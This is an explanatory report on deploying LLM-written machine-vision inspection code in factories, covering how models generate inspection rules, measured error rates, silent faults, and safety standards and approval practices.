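# Deploying LLM-written inspection code in factories: review, testing, audit and accountability

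## What LLM-written inspection code does on a production line

Inspection code is a program that uses measurements or images of a manufactured part to decide whether the part passes or fails. Factories have run such programs for decades, and until recently engineers wrote them by hand. Large language models (LLMs) can now write them from a description in English. *LogiCode* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration in which an expert states what a correct product looks like and GPT-4 turns the statement into a Python program that returns a verdict with reasons. *3 Ways AI Improves Real-Time Vision Inspection with Python*, a later commercial example from the engineering firm DMC, describes how the firm used AI coding tools on a system that went into production checking tortillas on a conveyor belt.

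Such a program may be only a few dozen lines long. But on many production lines nobody rechecks the parts it passes, so a single coding mistake can let defective parts leave the factory.

### One tray through the station

In an invented example, the product is a tray that holds a connector and a cable. Each tray must hold exactly one cable, 95 to 105 mm long, in a colour that matches the connector. These rules resemble those for a real cable-and-connector product in the images that Zhang and colleagues used, where the faulty examples include a second cable and cables of the wrong length or colour.

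A sensor detects the tray on the conveyor and signals a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machines. The PLC then triggers a camera. *Integration of Machine Vision and PLC-Based Control for Scalable Quality Inspection* (Maślanka, Jancarczyk and Rysinski, 2025) describes a laboratory station of this kind, built from ordinary industrial parts, with a camera exposure of 15 milliseconds.

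Next comes the perception step, which finds and measures the objects in the image. For the tray it has to locate every cable, work out each one's length in millimetres and identify the colours. Only then do the rules apply. Written in Python, they might look like this:

```python
def inspect(cables, connector):
    if len(cables) != 1:
        return "FAIL", "wrong number of cables"
    cable = cables[0]
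    if not 95 <= cable.length_mm <= 105:
        return "FAIL", "cable length out of range"
    if cable.colour != connector.colour:
        return "FAIL", "cable colour does not match connector"
    return "PASS", ""
```

These lines of code don't measure anything. If two cables lie on top of each other and the perception step detects them as one, the count is 1, the first rule finds no fault, and the tray wrongly passes even though the rules are correct.

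An LLM can also write code for the perception step, as in DMC's tortilla project. The first version separated yellow tortillas from a blue belt by calculating how far each pixel's colour was from the belt's average colour, which was accurate but slow. With an AI tool's help, the engineers halved each image's width and height, which cut the computation by three quarters, and later replaced the distance calculation with a permitted range for each colour value. DMC reports similar accuracy after the change. Each such shortcut can still slightly change which pixels count as tortilla and which as belt, and DMC itself warns that engineers must verify AI-generated code.

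The inspection code sends its verdict to the PLC, which acts on it. Vision Systems Design's *Automated inspection station rejects defects* describes a battery-cap station where the PLC fires a puff of compressed air to blow a bad cap out of its slot. The cap has moved past the camera by then, so the puff has to be timed correctly. Roboflow, a vendor of vision software, advises that the vision program should report only a result such as FAIL and leave the machine's movements to the PLC, which already has the signals that show whether the line is running and the reject station is free.

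A person then usually checks the rejected part. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes this process for circuit boards. Boards that the automatic inspection flags go to a manual station, where an operator finds that many of them are fine, while the rest go straight to the next process step.

Maślanka and colleagues measured an average end-to-end time of 55 to 59 milliseconds and estimated that the station could handle 700 to 950 parts a minute on short cycles. The tray line is much slower. It makes 10,000 trays a day, or one every 8.6 seconds if it runs round the clock.

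### Hand-written rules, trained classifiers and LLM-written rules

A rule is one explicit condition, such as the permitted range for cable length. *AI Quality Vision*, from Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, describes inspection with hand-written rules as a check against a list that someone wrote in advance. This approach is laborious because every new product configuration needs its own rules, which someone must write, test, validate and maintain. A car plant with many customer variants can end up with more of this work than its staff can handle.

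A trained image classifier learns from examples instead of following such a list. Engineers collect images, label them good or bad, and train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. For car connectors, Maślanka and colleagues used 100 hand-labelled images in each of three classes (acceptable, defective and not fully visible). The approach suits defects that are hard to put into numbers, such as stains or scratches that curve differently each time. Yuegang Zhao of KPM Analytics, a company that promotes these systems to food producers, says in DairyReporter's *Is AI vision worth the hype?* (2026) that gathering samples can take months, that an expert must monitor the system frequently afterwards, and that new lighting or a new supplier of raw material may force retraining.

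LLM-written rules, like hand-written ones, are lines of text with limits in them that a person can read and a cheap computer can run. A project at Aalen University uses a model to generate classical vision workflows from sample images and a plain-language description, so that a factory need not go back to a programming specialist for every change. This saves time if writing the code was the bottleneck, but generating code faster does not shorten testing, validation or maintenance. Those may take longer, because the engineer who checks the code lacks the understanding that comes from writing it.

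Averroes' *AI vs Rule Based Machine Vision* (2026) gives the usual reasons for choosing explicit rules over neural networks that learn from examples: each verdict traces back to a particular rule and threshold, the program needs little computing power, and engineers can validate it easily. These reasons carry some weight coming from Averroes, which sells the neural networks. The same properties attract people who generate rules with LLMs in other fields. For example, *CodeAD* (2025) has a model write Python rules that detect faults in computer logs, and presents them as readable and quick to run. When the tray code fails a tray for a cable of 93 mm, the operator can check the length with a ruler, but can't check a classifier's score of 0.83 that way.

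An explicit rule catches only the defects its author foresaw. A cable with a nick in its insulation satisfies all three tray rules and passes every time. This is one reason factories combine rules with neural networks. In MVPro Media's *AI Isn’t Replacing rule-based Machine Vision, It’s Making It Better*, Heiko Eisele, president of the vision-software company MVTec LLC, says "we barely see AI-only solutions" and describes classical techniques as still essential for alignment and precise measurement. Eisele has classical software to sell, but Averroes, which has the opposite commercial interest, also reports that most lines use both. In the tray example, a neural network might well find the cable in the image, while the three explicit rules determine whether it passes.

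### Frozen code and models that work during inspection

One way to use an LLM in inspection is to have it write the code before production starts. A person then approves the code, and the factory runs it unchanged. With this frozen code, no language model takes part in individual inspection decisions. *LLM-assisted workflow generation for low-cost visual inspection and image analysis* (2025), from Tampere University in Finland, describes a system that fits this pattern. Models write Python modules, and the user exports the finished configuration and runs it, in the trial case to count knots in plywood.

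The model can instead run during production, as parts move down the line. ViperGPT, a research system from 2023, has a model write code to answer a question about an image. AnomalyGPT has a model judge the industrial image directly, without writing a program. Both approaches would let a factory inspect for something nobody had written a rule for, perhaps even the nicked cable. But the quality engineer could no longer read the logic for each tray before it is used.

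The choice between freezing the code and generating it at run time matters more when a model's output varies more. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 generate the code for each product twenty times from the same instructions. Some of the programs left out part of the required logic, and some would not run. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but the timing of code generation still determines where any variation has its effect. If the code is frozen, an engineer can discard a bad program before it reaches the line, whereas generating code at run time can make the inspection vary from tray to tray. Speed and cost also matter. A model that took two seconds to answer could keep up with the tray line, but on a line running 700 parts a minute, about 23 parts would pass in that time.

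Frozen code gives the same verdict on the same image, but not necessarily on the same part, since two photographs of one tray differ. When Maślanka and colleagues varied the room lighting by 20% and put a little dust on the lens cover, accuracy stayed above 93%, but fluctuating light raised the rate of wrongly rejected parts by 2 to 3%. The Tampere work also found that larger changes in lighting or scale might require someone to retune the program's parameters, so the code would no longer be exactly what the engineer approved. In the Polish station, an operator can also change the tolerances from a screen. Widening the cable range to 94–106 mm, for example, would change which parts pass without changing the program file.

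### Escapes and false rejects

Inspection code can pass a defective part, which is called an escape, or fail a good part, which is called a false reject. The electronics industry calls these errors slips and false calls. In American aviation, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires manufacturers to have procedures for "quality escapes", meaning products that have left the quality system without conforming to it.

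Each error has its own rate, with its own denominator:

- miss rate = defective parts passed ÷ all defective parts
- false-reject rate = good parts failed ÷ all good parts

Suppose that 0.5% of the 10,000 daily trays are defective, so 50 are bad and 9,950 are good. If the code has a miss rate of 2% and a false-reject rate of 1%, it will pass one bad tray a day and reject about 100 good ones.

| Trays per day | Code passes | Code fails | Total |
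|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| Good | 9,850 | 100 | 9,950 |
| Total | 9,851 | 149 | 10,000 |

Two thirds of the rejected trays are therefore good, although the code classifies 99% of all trays correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that passed every tray would be right 99.5% of the time and would let through all 50 bad ones. Pfab and Rothering make the same criticism of circuit-board inspection research, where papers often report accuracy on data in which real defects are rare.

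The two errors trade off because measurement is imperfect. Suppose length readings scatter around the true length in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. A cable of 94.5 mm is too short, but about 16% of the time it will read 95 mm or more and pass. If the engineer raises the lower limit in the code to 96 mm, the short cable passes only about once in 700 attempts, but the code now rejects a good cable of 95.5 mm 84% of the time, up from 16%. A guide to measurement uncertainty from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2012) treats the choice of acceptance limits as a balance between the consumer's risk of receiving a bad item and the producer's risk of throwing away a good one.

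The right balance between slips and false calls depends on how much harm each does. Pfab and Rothering consider slips much worse, because a bad board disrupts later production while a false call takes up an operator's time. For software that screens out false calls before they reach the operator, they consider it realistic to aim for a slip rate of at most 1% and at least 40% fewer good boards sent for manual checking. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) notes that too many false rejects also reduce output and operators' confidence in the system, but that aggressive filtering of false alarms may filter out genuine defects.

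Better measurement can reduce both errors at once, but the gain may be smaller than expected. Maślanka and colleagues had the PLC decide by majority vote among three inspection results, and false rejects fell from 7.5% to 5.4%. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have cut the rate to about 1.6%. Most of the errors therefore probably repeated from one image to the next, as a reflection on shiny metal would, and voting does not correct an error that appears in every image.

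Escapes are also harder to count than false rejects, which causes much of the difficulty in judging inspection code. An operator can find false rejects in the reject bin, but escapes leave with the good product. On the tray line, the recheck shows that 49 of the 149 rejected trays are truly defective, but not whether the day's production contained 50 defective trays or 80. The code would have missed 2% of the defective trays in the first case and 39% in the second, and the reject bin would contain the same trays in both.

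Somebody has to recheck accepted parts. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes a simple way to do this for sensors in a particle detector at CERN. The software selects suspicious images for a human inspector and adds 10% of the images it considers normal to the same pile. The mixture also keeps the inspector alert, since a person who saw only suspicious images would tend to agree with the software every time. On the tray line, a 10% recheck would cover about 985 accepted trays a day and include an escape about once every ten days, though the inspector might miss it.

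### The people and companies involved

The manufacturer owns the line and ships the trays. It often hires a system integrator, such as DMC, to build the station and make the camera, software and PLC work together. A software vendor such as MVTec supplies the vision tools, and plans to add AI-assisted coding to them. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the LLM that writes the rules. The LLM has only the description of the cable, the connector and the limits that someone on the project chose to supply. Inside the plant, a quality engineer decides what counts as a defect and approves the code, while an operator runs the station and rechecks what it rejects. One company may fill several of these roles, and a large manufacturer may do everything except train the model. Who is responsible for an escape depends on the law and the contracts.

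## How models write inspection rules, and how often the rules are wrong

To write the three tray rules, a model needs a description of a good tray and functions for examining the image. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 both in 2024. GPT-4 is long out of date, but their paper on LogiCode describes the whole process, from an expert's rules to verdicts on images, and gives counts of the failures along the way.

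### From an expert's rules to a program

An expert first studies images of normal products and writes down the rules they meet, such as the permitted range for cable length. The model then receives a prompt containing these rules and instructions to break the task into sub-tasks before writing a Python function that takes an image and returns a true-or-false verdict with a list of reasons.

GPT-4 turns each rule into a condition and selects an image function to supply the value it needs. Of the five functions, `find()` retrieves the objects in the image, `locate()` gives their positions, `count()` counts those that meet some criterion, `color()` identifies colours and `size()` returns dimensions. For the cable-length rule, the model selects `size()` and compares the result with the two limits. It joins the conditions into one program, which Python runs on each image.

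The test images showed juice bottles, breakfast boxes, pushpins, bags of screws and cable connectors. All the defects were logical, meaning that each part was intact but the number, size, position or combination of parts was wrong. The generated code had an accuracy of 0.989 and a recall of 1.000, meaning that it caught every defective image. The best of the seven trained detectors in the comparison had an average accuracy of 0.852.

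Getting a working program was much less reliable. Of GPT-4's 100 programs, 20 for each product, only 59 succeeded, while 27 omitted something the rules required and 14 failed with errors. The success rate ranged from 80% for pushpins to 35% for juice bottles. The 50% error rate in the published table for the bags of screws looks like a misprint, because it makes that product's three shares add up to 145%. An error rate of 5% would bring the total to 100% and match the printed average.

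Zhang and colleagues report perfect recall, even though their process leaves something out of a quarter of its programs. They averaged five sets of experiments for each product. If each set had used a program picked at random, the chance that all 25 programs were complete would be less than one in a million. The accuracy figures therefore almost certainly describe programs that somebody had already checked for completeness, and a factory would have to do that checking itself.

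Even the successful programs sometimes gave the wrong reason for a verdict. Three researchers judged the explanations correct in 96.3% of cases on average, but in 90.1% of cases for juice bottles. On the tray line, an operator who reads "cable length out of range" will measure the cable. If the real fault is the colour, the operator may find the length correct and put the tray back among the good ones.

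The test also understates how troublesome false rejects would be in production. For the cable connectors, the code had a precision of 0.978, meaning that 97.8% of the images it failed were defective. It follows from the published scores that about half of the test images were defective and that the code failed about 2% of the good ones. On the tray line, where only 0.5% of trays are defective, code that failed 2% of good trays would reject about 200 of them a day along with the 50 bad ones, and precision would drop to about 20%.

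### What happens when the code has to look at the image

`find()` reads outlines and labels that people made by hand for every image, including the test images, rather than analysing the picture itself, so the generated rules always received the right objects. The scores therefore measure whether the rules are correct when the perception step makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest replacing the annotations with methods that can outline objects from one example or none.

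*Global Logic and Local Search* (2026) turns a written specification into an executable inspection plan and uses SAM 3, a general-purpose segmentation model, to find the parts that the rules refer to. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) also use SAM 3 in *ADClaw*, which they tested on MVTec LOCO, the image collection that the LogiCode researchers had annotated. ADClaw's AUROC on the logical defects was 83.0%, meaning that a randomly chosen defective image had an 83.0% chance of getting a higher defect score than a randomly chosen good one.

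That measure differs from LogiCode's accuracy, and ADClaw runs on a fairly small model with 9 billion parameters, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, ADClaw, a 2026 system that had to find the parts itself, did noticeably worse than LogiCode, a 2024 system that was given that information. Perception probably accounts for much of the difference.

The Tampere project also worked on real images, using four language models to write 48 Python modules for three kinds of image operation. About two thirds of the modules worked the first time. The abstract of *LLM-assisted workflow generation for low-cost visual inspection and image analysis* gives the rate as "66.77.9", probably 66.7 ± 7.9% with the plus-minus sign lost, since 32 successes out of 48 would give 66.7%. Repairs were usually small, such as adding a missing import or correcting a function whose inputs did not match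 the agreed interface.

Mistakes like these stop a program before it inspects any parts. The program exported in the plywood trial had a weakness that is harder to detect. It processed most test images correctly, but if the lighting or scale changed enough to require retuning, it would keep producing knot counts without warning that they had become unreliable.

### Rules that run and rules that work

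The clearest evidence that LLM-written rules can run but still detect problems poorly comes from cloud computing. In *ARGOS*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had language models write Python rules that monitor measurements from computer systems and flag when something is wrong. They generated 50 rules for each measurement in a public dataset from internet companies. Only 4.8% of the rules had syntax errors. The rest ran, but their average F1 score was 0.129, compared with 0.819 for the best trained detector.

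F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. The tray code that catches 49 of 50 bad trays and also rejects 100 good ones has a recall of 0.98 but a precision of 49 ÷ 149, or 0.33, so its F1 is 0.49. If half of all trays were defective, the same code with the same error rates would score 0.985. An F1 score measured at one defect rate therefore can't be applied at another, and readers can't tell from it alone how many defects got through. Argos counts an incident as caught if the rule flags any moment within it, but counts every wrongly flagged moment as a separate false alarm, so a very low score there may reflect many false alarms more than many misses.

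Another reason not to apply the 0.129 directly to inspection code is that the models in Argos had to discover the rule from data and labels. For the tray, an expert states the limits and the model only has to translate them into Python, which is much easier. But a factory sets the harder task whenever it gives a model pictures of good and bad parts and asks for a program that tells them apart.

Gu and colleagues raised the scores by having the model test and revise its rules in a loop. One agent proposes a rule. A repair agent runs it on dummy data and uses any error messages to correct the code until it runs. A review agent then measures the rule's accuracy on labelled examples. If the rule is less accurate than the previous version, the review agent is shown what changed in the code and some examples that only the older version got right. It then tries again or reverts to the older version.

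The repair agent eliminated all the syntax errors. The review agent multiplied the average F1 by 3.8 on the internet-company data, 11.3 on data from Yahoo and 1.2 on Microsoft's own data. When the system generated five candidates in each round and kept the best one, the finished rules reached an F1 of 0.890 on the internet-company data. They still did worse than the trained detector on 3 of 19 measurements, once scoring 0.67 against 0.99. Combining the rules with the detector removed those shortfalls and brought the average to 0.897.

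These final scores are the best of five trials, so a single run would probably score lower. The loop also needs labelled examples of the defects it is meant to catch. The tray factory can photograph plenty of good trays but has only about 50 bad ones a day, and perhaps few of those have a cable of the wrong colour. If the labelled examples include no such tray, the review agent cannot detect that the colour rule is missing.

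### When no rule applies

*CodeAD* uses a similar loop to write rules for computer logs, but it produces one set that recognises normal stretches of log and another that recognises abnormal ones. The system tries the normal rules first, then the abnormal ones. If nothing matches, it labels the stretch normal, because real faults are rare and this default is meant to limit false alarms.

On logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, 99.3% of the rules' alarms were real, but recall was 77.5%, so the rules missed more than a fifth of the anomalies. Each missed anomaly either matched a normal rule by mistake or matched no rule and passed by default. A hand-written rule system in the same comparison caught 99.8% of the anomalies, but only 5.3% of its alarms were real.

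Labelling unknown cases as normal may suit engineers who would otherwise get more alerts than they can handle, but in inspection code it would let every unforeseen defect through. Failing whatever the rules do not recognise would send every unfamiliar but harmless tray to an operator. The person who writes the specification has to choose between the two, because a model given no instruction will still write code that does one or the other.

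In *CodeAD*, replacing GPT-4o in the loop with the newer GPT-5-mini raised the average F1 over three sets of logs from 90.4% to 92.3%, though the two models tied at 87.0% on Thunderbird. Removing the repair agent from the loop made far more difference, cutting the Thunderbird score from 87.0% to 30.4%. GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model in any of these experiments. Later models presumably write code with fewer plain errors, but they still can't include a limit that nobody gave them.

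Amazon has gone furthest in using such rules. *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (Zhang and Jain, 2026) describes rules that the company uses to monitor a weekly measure of stock health for each of its hundreds of millions of products. To label the data, several models each vote several times on a chart of a product's history, and a label counts only if all the models agree. People review samples of the labels and adjust the instructions. A model then writes rules from the labelled data and revises them after feedback on whether they flag too few or too many problems. The final rules are chosen from several candidates using data not used to write or revise them.

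On 10,000 products with 892 anomalies, the rules had a recall of 91.03% and a precision of 93.01%, so they missed about 80 anomalies. Claude Sonnet 4 would have missed about 45 if it had judged each chart directly, but it took 18,234 seconds (about five hours), while the rules took 4.27 seconds. The rules also return the same answer every time, unlike the models that judged charts directly.

These figures measure how well the rules reproduce labels that models generated and people reviewed. Requiring unanimity also removes many of the doubtful cases, where a rule is most likely to go wrong, so the rules look more accurate than they would if those cases were included.

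Early in the Amazon work, the models gave inconsistent labels when a product's value rose moderately after a long run of zeros. Zhang and Jain report that this disagreement led the human experts to set an explicit threshold, a need they might otherwise have missed. The approach would transfer well to a factory, where several models could write the tray code from the same description. If one program passed a cable of exactly 105 mm and another failed it, the description would need to specify whether that length is acceptable.

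### Code that nobody approved in advance

ADClaw writes new code while it inspects each part, unlike the systems described so far, in which the model finishes its work before the code goes into service. It starts with a possible defect, such as a missing screw, writes a short program to test for it, and uses the result to write another. In one example, the first check found every expected part present, which ruled out a missing screw. A second check compared the washer's shape with normal examples and classified the washer as broken.

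Writing checks on the spot improved detection. On MVTec LOCO, across both logical and structural defects, ADClaw had an AUROC of 84.1%, compared with 80.9% for a version that had the same visual tools but could only choose which one to call next.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the full system took 25 to 31 seconds per image, depending on its settings, and 92% to 94% of inspections finished and produced a report. At the most reliable setting, an inspection took 27.4 seconds. The tray line produces a tray every 8.6 seconds, so it would need four such systems running in parallel, and about 600 trays a day would still have no report.

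To approve frozen code, the quality engineer reads a few dozen lines once. ADClaw averaged 4.4 steps per image at its most reliable setting, which would come to about 44,000 steps a day on the tray line, and no engineer could read the code for all of them. The engineer can still approve the parts that stay fixed, which are ADClaw's rules for a normal product, organised and reviewed by people in advance, and its formula for reaching a verdict. The system supports a suspected defect only if it has enough pieces of evidence, their weighted average score is above a threshold, and they are consistent about where the defect is and what it is.

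The engineer can examine the formula, but its measurements come from code written moments earlier. If that code measures the connector instead of the cable, the approved formula will run as intended on the wrong number. Because every condition must hold before the system supports a defect finding, somebody also has to decide what happens to a part when the evidence is incomplete.

Reviewing the code afterwards is feasible. Wu and colleagues replayed the recorded steps for 1,000 images, handling intermediate results in two different ways, and the outputs matched every time. A factory that kept the code could therefore reconstruct how a tray passed inspection, but it could not promise a customer that the next tray would undergo the same checks.

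The question of approval also arises with ordinary commercial tools. LandingAI promises that its VisionAgent will turn a prompt into vision code in minutes. Quality Magazine reports that version 25.05 of HDevelopEVO, MVTec's programming environment for machine vision, adds an AI chat, agents and code completion, with a choice of cloud, self-hosted or local models. The assistant described in Roboflow's *Updated Workflows AI Assistant* (2026) writes custom Python blocks and checks that the resulting workflow runs. Roboflow also lets outside agents such as Claude and Codex build workflows from a request as short as "detect defects".

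A workflow that runs may still be wrong, as the Argos rules were. Roboflow's own agent can build a workflow from a user's picture, and then tests it on the same picture. This test catches a workflow that crashes or finds nothing, but it doesn't show whether the workflow will work on the next tray, which may be at a different angle or have a defect that wasn't in the picture.

The deployment setting matters as much as the check. According to Roboflow's documentation, one mode makes every save by the agent live at once, while the other keeps the agent's edits as drafts until someone with the right permission clicks a button to deploy them. Only the second mode is compatible with frozen code, and a factory could lose its approval step by leaving the first selected.

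A more restrictive design prevents the model from writing any code. In the thesis *Improvement in Human Machine Interaction in Industrial Test Bench*, Rio (2026) built a system for a commercial test bench in which operators describe a test in plain language. The model may only select and arrange blocks that people have already validated, and an ordinary program checks the proposed sequence before anything changes. The system worked technically, but Rio concluded that the model's benefits did not justify its drawbacks. It used many tokens, its output was uncertain, and it needed a constant cloud connection, which conflicted with factories' data-security rules. Rio recommends further work on the visual editor that operators use to build the blocks by hand. These findings come from one product at one company, and a local model would remove the need for a cloud connection.

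### Faults that raise no error

Silent faults are more dangerous than a crash on the first tray, which everyone notices. With a silent fault, the program runs and returns a well-formed verdict that is wrong. Any of five kinds of silent fault can cause the tray code to let defects escape.

The model may omit a rule. Suppose it writes the count and length rules but leaves out the colour rule. Every good tray still passes, so a test on good trays alone will never find the omission. A tray with a red cable in a blue connector also passes. If 10 of the day's 50 defective trays have the wrong colour, all 10 pass, and the only outward sign is slightly fewer rejects. Omitting a rule was the most common failure among the LogiCode programs, at 27 in 100.

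**A wrong unit or threshold** is easy to notice when the mistake is large. If the code reads centimetres as millimetres, it fails every tray and someone notices within a minute. Small mistakes take longer to notice. If the image has 4.0 pixels to the millimetre and the code divides by 3.9, it measures every cable as 2.6% too long. A 100 mm cable is measured as 102.6 mm and correctly passes, but a 93 mm cable is measured as 95.4 mm and passes when it should fail.

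Some wrong limits give the right answers for a while. The model might write the tolerance as 5% instead of 5 mm, which makes no difference for a 100 mm cable. But when the factory changes to a 200 mm cable with the same 5 mm tolerance, the code will accept anything from 190 to 210 mm. Argos shows how much one number can matter with an example of a hand-written rule that scored an F1 of 0.05 with its threshold at 1 and 0.99 with its threshold at 3.

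**A pass on error.** One way to make a crashing program run is to catch the error and carry on:

```python
try:
    verdict = inspect(find_cables(image), find_connector(image))
except Exception:
    verdict = ("PASS", "")
```

If glare makes the measurement fail on 1% of trays, this code passes 100 trays a day without inspecting them. At the usual defect rate, that adds one escape every two days. More defects escape when the defect itself causes the error. If `inspect` read the first cable in the list without checking the count, it would crash on a tray with no cable, and the lines above would then pass that tray. The same thing happens without a crash if the code's last line returns PASS for any case the earlier conditions don't cover, much as *CodeAD* does with unfamiliar logs.

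**A rule fitted to the sample images.** The engineer shows the model several trays with mismatched colours, and in all of them the cable happens to be red and the connector blue. The model writes:

```python
if cable.colour == "red" and connector.colour == "blue":
    return "FAIL", "cable colour does not match connector"
```

This gets every sample right but passes a green cable in a blue connector. Models do make this mistake. *CodeAD* found that generated rules relied on details such as a particular IP address, and its system includes an agent whose only job is to make rules more general. The agent improved between 46% and 100% of the rules, depending on the dataset. The choice of examples mattered even more. When the model was no longer shown normal and abnormal logs that closely resembled each other, the F1 score on the Thunderbird dataset fell from 87.0% to 35.6%.

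A rule with correct logic can still give the wrong result if the perception step returns a value the rule wasn't written to handle. For example, the perception step might return "unknown" when the light is too poor to identify a colour. If it does so for both the cable and the connector, the rule treats the two values as a match and passes the tray. LogiCode's tests could not have revealed a fault like this, because the hand-made annotations always supplied the colour.

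Length can be mismeasured in the same way. The rule needs the length of the cable, but the perception step may return the straight-line distance between its ends. A 108 mm cable, curved so that its ends are 103 mm apart, will pass, and a good 97 mm cable may fail if it bends enough. An engineer could reread all three rules and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in what `length_mm` measures.

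## Deciding what the code may control and writing its specification

Silent faults like these can go unnoticed for weeks, so before anyone asks a model for code, the factory should work out what would happen if the check passed every part for a month. On the tray line, about 1,500 defective trays would leave the factory in 30 days. They could lead to refunds or injuries, depending on what customers use the trays for. These possible consequences determine how much evidence the factory needs and who should approve the code.

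### Three checks with different consequences

If the cable and connector have to match only for appearance, a silent fault in the code costs money. With 10 mismatched trays a day, 300 would go out in a month, and some customers would send them back. Ordinary evidence is enough here: a trial on trays of known colour, regular rechecks of accepted trays, and a code review by a colleague who did not prompt the model. The line's quality engineer can approve the code.

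The same tray needs stronger evidence if the cable is the earth lead of an electric heater. A lead that is too short can pull loose, and a later fault inside the heater can then make its metal case live. The factory needs a measured miss rate for short leads, since an average over all defects could hide a poor result on the dangerous one. It also needs a second check that catches the same defect in a different way, such as a mechanical length gauge. An electrical test of the finished heater wouldn't work, because a short lead conducts normally until it comes loose. If the camera misses 2% of short leads and the gauge misses 5%, together they miss 0.1%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If someone copied both limits from the same outdated drawing, the two checks will make the same mistake. Someone outside the project who has the authority to stop the launch should approve the inspection.

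Suppose a pneumatic pusher removes the failed trays, and an engineer proposes that the inspection camera also stop the pusher when it detects a hand. Stopping the pusher would be a safety function, which is a machine function whose failure could injure someone. IEC 62061, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the control systems that perform such functions on machines. Its 2021 edition added a functional safety plan. A risk assessment gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), with SIL 1 the least demanding, and an assessor independent of the designers examines the evidence.

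A production record good enough to support a SIL 1 claim would take far too long to build up. In *IEC 61508*, a presentation from the certification company UL Solutions, EL-Sayed (2024) calculates how long the software would have to run without failing. If failures occur at random, once per million hours on average, the chance of getting through *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/1,000,000). That chance falls to 5% at about 3 million hours, so a factory would need that many failure-free hours for 95% confidence, which would take one station running nonstop about 342 years. Assessors therefore judge software mainly by how its developers specified, wrote and checked it.

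It would be easier for the tray factory to buy a certified light curtain and connect it to a safety PLC that stops the pusher whatever the inspection code returns. The code can then signal that a tray should be removed, but it cannot move the pusher while a hand is in the way.

A program can also become part of a safety function without any change to its code. If a technician later uses its "no tray present" signal to unlock a guard door, the safety of a worker's hands depends on a program that the factory approved for checking colours. The approval should therefore list every device that may act on the program's output.

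### What CISA and its partners advise

On December 3, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance's most direct statement about language models, in a table of risks under reliability, is that they and similar systems "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It explains that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information.

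In this guidance, "safety" always means functional safety, which concerns physical harm from the equipment. The sentence therefore applies to the hand in front of the pusher but not to the colour of the cable. The guidance is voluntary, and CISA addresses it to owners and operators of critical infrastructure, which may not include a tray factory.

The sentence clearly rules out a model that watches for hands as the machine runs. It is less clear whether it rules out frozen code, which the model finishes writing before any decision is made. The reasons behind the advice still apply to frozen code, because if the model invents a plausible limit while writing it, every later decision will use that limit. CISA also urges caution where AI actively updates control logic, and recommends points at which a person can intervene.

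Other parts of the guidance are also useful for ordinary quality checks. It says operators should consider whether an established technique already meets the need, and that any AI-enabled process should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual work. It also states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

### How safety standards classify software tools

With frozen code, engineers have to ask how far they can trust the program that helped produce it, as they have long asked about compilers. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety in electronic systems, sorts such tools into three classes. The last column of the table below applies these classes, as EL-Sayed describes them, to a language model.

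| Class | What the tool's output can do | Conventional example | Language model doing similar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Contributes nothing to the running program | Text editor | Summarises project meetings |
| T2 | Helps to test or check the program; can miss a fault but cannot create one | Static analysis tool | Writes tests |
| T3 | Contributes directly or indirectly to the running program | Compiler | Writes the rules |

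A model that writes code for a safety function is a T3 tool. The user must have evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation, record the tool in the project's configuration, and qualify each new version. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is trustworthy enough for a particular use.

A model that drafts the specification is harder to classify. IEC 61508 lists requirements tools without code generation as an example of T1, which needs no qualification. But if an engineer pastes the drafted specification straight into a prompt, its wording contributes to the running program, so T3 is arguably the right class. EL-Sayed criticises the standard for requiring no risk analysis for T1 tools, even where their errors could affect safety.

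ISO 26262, the car industry's equivalent, considers both whether an error in the tool could affect safety and how likely the user is to prevent or detect that error. Under aviation's DO-330, a tool needs qualification when an organisation intends to rely on its output without full manual verification, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

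None of these standards governs a purely cosmetic check. For a safety PLC, however, the tool class matters in practice. Rockwell Automation's *Application Development and Testing* states that the company's programming software is certified under the tool clause of IEC 61508, so users need no further justification for it, but they must justify any other tool they use alongside it. An engineer who pastes LLM-written code into the certified software therefore has to justify using the LLM.

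### Whether anyone can qualify a language model

Several people who work on certification argue that a language model cannot readily be qualified as a tool, so someone must verify its output every time. Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, objects in the talk *AI-Based Tooling* that AI results are probabilistic while qualification expects predictable behaviour. Charrier wants a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs" and recommends tracing everything a model generates and recording whether someone has reviewed it. Seres's company sells a tool for this.

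Unpredictability is the weaker part of the argument, because a factory that runs a local model with fixed settings can often get the same program from the same prompt. But repeatability does not help if the model leaves out the colour rule every time.

A more serious obstacle is that there is nothing to qualify the model against. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that checks other software mathematically, lists what DO-330 would require of that program, including a document that defines its intended behaviour and the limits of its coverage. A compiler's developers can write such a document because a programming language has defined rules, but nobody can write one for a model that accepts any request in English.

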